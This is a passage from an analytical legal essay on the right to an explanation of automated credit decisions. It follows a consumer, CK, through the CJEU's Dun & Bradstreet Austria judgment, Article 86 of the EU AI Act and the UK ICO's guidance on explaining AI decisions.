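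The case also raised the question of who had made the decision, because one company produced the score and another refused the contract. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the judges had already held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it.

### What the Court required

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", because they can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must still provide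 an explanation even if its software is complex.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. It left the Vienna court to decide what CK should receive. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. A counterfactual alone could fail that test, since someone told "you would have got the contract with a higher income" still wouldn't know what other data the company used.

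A letter that meets the requirements might read like this (the details are invented):

> Your score was 52 out of 100, and the operator required 60. We used your age, your payment record and how long you have lived at your address. An unpaid bill from March 2018 lowered your score the most. Without it, you would have scored 67 and received the contract. Your recent move also lowered your score slightly. If the bill is not yours, or you have paid it, please tell us. You can also ask a member of staff to review the decision.

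CK could use the letter to challenge the decision, even though it contains no formula. The letter would be harder to write if the score depended only on facts such as her age, sex and address. She could not act on the statement "You would have got the contract if you were 20 years older", but it could be valuable evidence in a discrimination claim.

Some national courts had required companies to disclose less. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, reports that an Amsterdam appeal court required only the general weights of the factors across all cases. CK could not learn from those weights that one unpaid bill had decided her case. That approach is hard to defend after the 2025 judgment, under which the right covers the result as well as the mechanism.

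The Court did not consider evidence on which explanations help people contest decisions. In the credit experiment by Belton and colleagues, the explanation that best helped people challenge flawed logic made them worse at noticing incorrect data. CK has the right to challenge both, so a lender would need to test whether its letter helps people identify each kind of error.

### An explanation can be clear and false

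The first explanation CK received was easy to read, but the Vienna court saw clear signs that it did not match the facts. The information she received showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month. The Court of Justice of the European Union said that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain such a difference.

Advocate General Richard de la Tour, who advised the Court of Justice of the European Union on the case in 2024, wanted a stricter rule that would give people enough information to verify that the stated method and criteria really led to the result. The Court required explanations to be sound by insisting on the procedure "actually applied", but it did not adopt this test. CK could check whether she had left a bill unpaid in 2018, but she would need the formula or other people's scores to check whether it had lowered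 her score by 15 points. The Advocate General suggested that anonymised examples of similar cases could help.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, such as its formula, or other people's personal data, such as their scores, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule.

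In most cases the conflict may not arise. The Advocate General pointed out that a company doesn't owe people technical details they couldn't understand, so it can usually explain a decision without giving away its algorithm. But this means someone other than the customer has to check whether the explanation is true.

### This person, or an ordinary reader?

Suppose Dun & Bradstreet refuses two people, a statistician and someone who struggles to read official letters. The judgment clearly requires their explanations to differ in content if their data differ. It is less clear whether the company must also adapt the wording and amount of detail to each person, and the Vienna court did not ask about this.

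There is a good case that the explanation must suit the particular person who receives it. The right belongs to the individual, and its purpose is to let that individual contest the decision. An explanation they can't understand doesn't help them do that, even if most people would understand it. In the SCHUFA case, Advocate General Priit Pikamäe wrote that people should receive intelligible information "in accordance with their needs", and Advocate General Richard de la Tour agreed with the substance of that opinion. Article 12 also singles out information addressed to children, so the law already takes some account of who is reading.

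The case for writing to an ordinary reader rests partly on official guidelines from 2018, which call for information that would be "understood by an average member of the intended audience", as quoted by the law firm William Fry. The Advocate General's rule about technical details likewise refers to people without technical expertise in general. Adapting each letter to the recipient's reading ability would also create practical problems. A credit agency would have to collect more personal data to comply with a data protection law. It could also misuse the freedom to vary the wording, for instance by making the letter more soothing for people who seemed likely to complain. Such misuse would be easier to detect if everyone received the same wording.

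Technology Law Dispatch reports that the same guidelines also expect a company to use what it already knows about its audience. The most defensible reading seems to be a middle position, in which the content has to fit the individual and the wording has to suit an ordinary member of the group, unless the company knows that this person needs something else. It would know this if the second customer wrote back to say that the letter made no sense. The statistician would get less under this reading. The Advocate General would let a company add the formula, provided it also explains the decision, but would not require it to.

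Górski argues that technical explanations are the wrong thing to give consumers. A judge's written reasons set out facts, rules and an argument, and don't describe what went on in the judge's brain. Górski thinks a bank should likewise justify its refusal using the facts of the case, the law and the contract. CK might well find that more useful than a list of weights. But a bank could write a respectable justification for a refusal that really depended on something else, such as a postcode, so it should also explain what the software did.

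### The right in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a second right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of the high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems used in education, employment and law enforcement, and the trade body Leaseurope notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness also count as high-risk.

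| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones, including scores that another company draws strongly on | Those based on a listed system's output, even if a person decides |
| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | The same, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| What the person can ask for | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | The AI system's role in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision |
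| Who explains | The organisation responsible for processing the data | The organisation using the AI system |

Article 86 would help a job applicant whose recruiter had looked at an AI ranking but also given real weight to an interview. The GDPR right might not apply in that case, because a person made the decision. Article 86 requires "clear and meaningful" explanations but does not specify whether an ordinary reader must be able to understand them.

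The right in Article 86 would add little for CK, because it applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide it, and the GDPR gives her most of what she needs. Górski concludes that Article 86 doesn't apply to credit scoring, because Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive already entitles borrowers to an explanation whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of their data. That may go slightly too far, since Article 86 could still fill any gaps the directive leaves. The directive also covers credit agreements, which might not include a phone contract.

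Article 86 appears to have been in force since 2 August 2026. *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems, in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amendment does not mention it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains that provisions the EU did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026.

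However, few people may be able to use it yet. The postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A company could therefore argue that no system will legally be high-risk until December 2027. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems that are on the market before the high-risk rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this also exempts the companies using those systems from Article 86. Even so, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A court might interpret these provisions more generously, but for now someone in CK's position should rely on the GDPR. The GDPR could change too, because a separate proposal on data and privacy rules was still in the legislative process in July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Digital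 Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### The UK guidance and its five factors

The EU rules give little guidance on how to choose an explanation. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives more in *Explaining decisions made with AI*, written with The Alan Turing Institute and published in May 2020. This guidance describes good practice and is not a statutory code. In December 2025 the ICO said on its website that the guidance was under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, so organisations should check for changes before relying on it.

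The guidance distinguishes six types of explanation:

- **Rationale:** the reasons for the decision
- **Responsibility:** whom to contact about it
- **Data:** what information went into it and where that came from
- **Fairness:** what the organisation did to prevent bias
- **Safety and performance:** how well the system works and how the organisation tested it
- **Impact:** what the decision means for the person

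The ICO's *What are the contextual factors?* names five factors that affect which of these people will want. The ICO identified them through research, particularly with members of the public. Applied to CK, with the nearest part of SAGE alongside, they look like this:

| Factor | CK's case | Explanations favoured | Nearest part of SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Credit checks, where people worry about bias | Fairness | Setting |
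| Impact | Significant, but not a matter of life or death | Fairness, safety and performance, impact | Setting, ethics |
| Data | Social data, some of which she can change | Rationale, data, fairness | None |
| Urgency | She has time to think | None in particular | Setting |
| Audience | The general public, with little expertise | Responsibility, parts of safety and performance | Audience |

Together, the factors favour all six types of explanation, so they don't narrow the choice much, but they could help decide the order. CK needs the rationale and the data first, because she can't contest the decision without them, and then someone to contact. The invented letter above covers these three but leaves out fairness and how often the score is wrong, which the company could put on a second page.

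The data factor is a useful addition to SAGE, because whether people can change the facts behind a decision affects which counterfactual is worth giving them. But the ICO also uses it to guess what people want. It expects them to be less likely to disagree with a result based on biological data, such as a diagnosis from genetic tests. Patients may have good reason to question a diagnosis even though they can't change their genes. SAGE treats the reader's goals as a separate factor, which should prompt a designer to ask people what they want.

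The two also treat ethics differently. In SAGE, the designer has to take fairness into account, while under the UK guidance a company should also tell the reader about it. A company could follow the guidance by describing its checks for bias, but the description wouldn't help CK much if the checks were poor.

The ICO's general rule is to accommodate the most vulnerable people, using plain language and, where possible, visual aids. It also tells organisations to consider whether anyone needs reasonable adjustments under equality law. This is safer than writing for the average reader, but it is mostly a way of making one version work for everybody. The ICO's research into what people want did not show whether the statistician loses anything by it, and a matching test would be needed to find out.

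The approaches differ most in whom they consider first. SAGE starts with the immediate recipients of an explanation, so a designer could have written a full specification for the phone operator's staff and left CK out, as the patients were in the triage example. The UK guidance starts with the person the decision is about, then adds staff and auditors. The GDPR goes further by requiring the company to include CK in the audience once she asks for an explanation.
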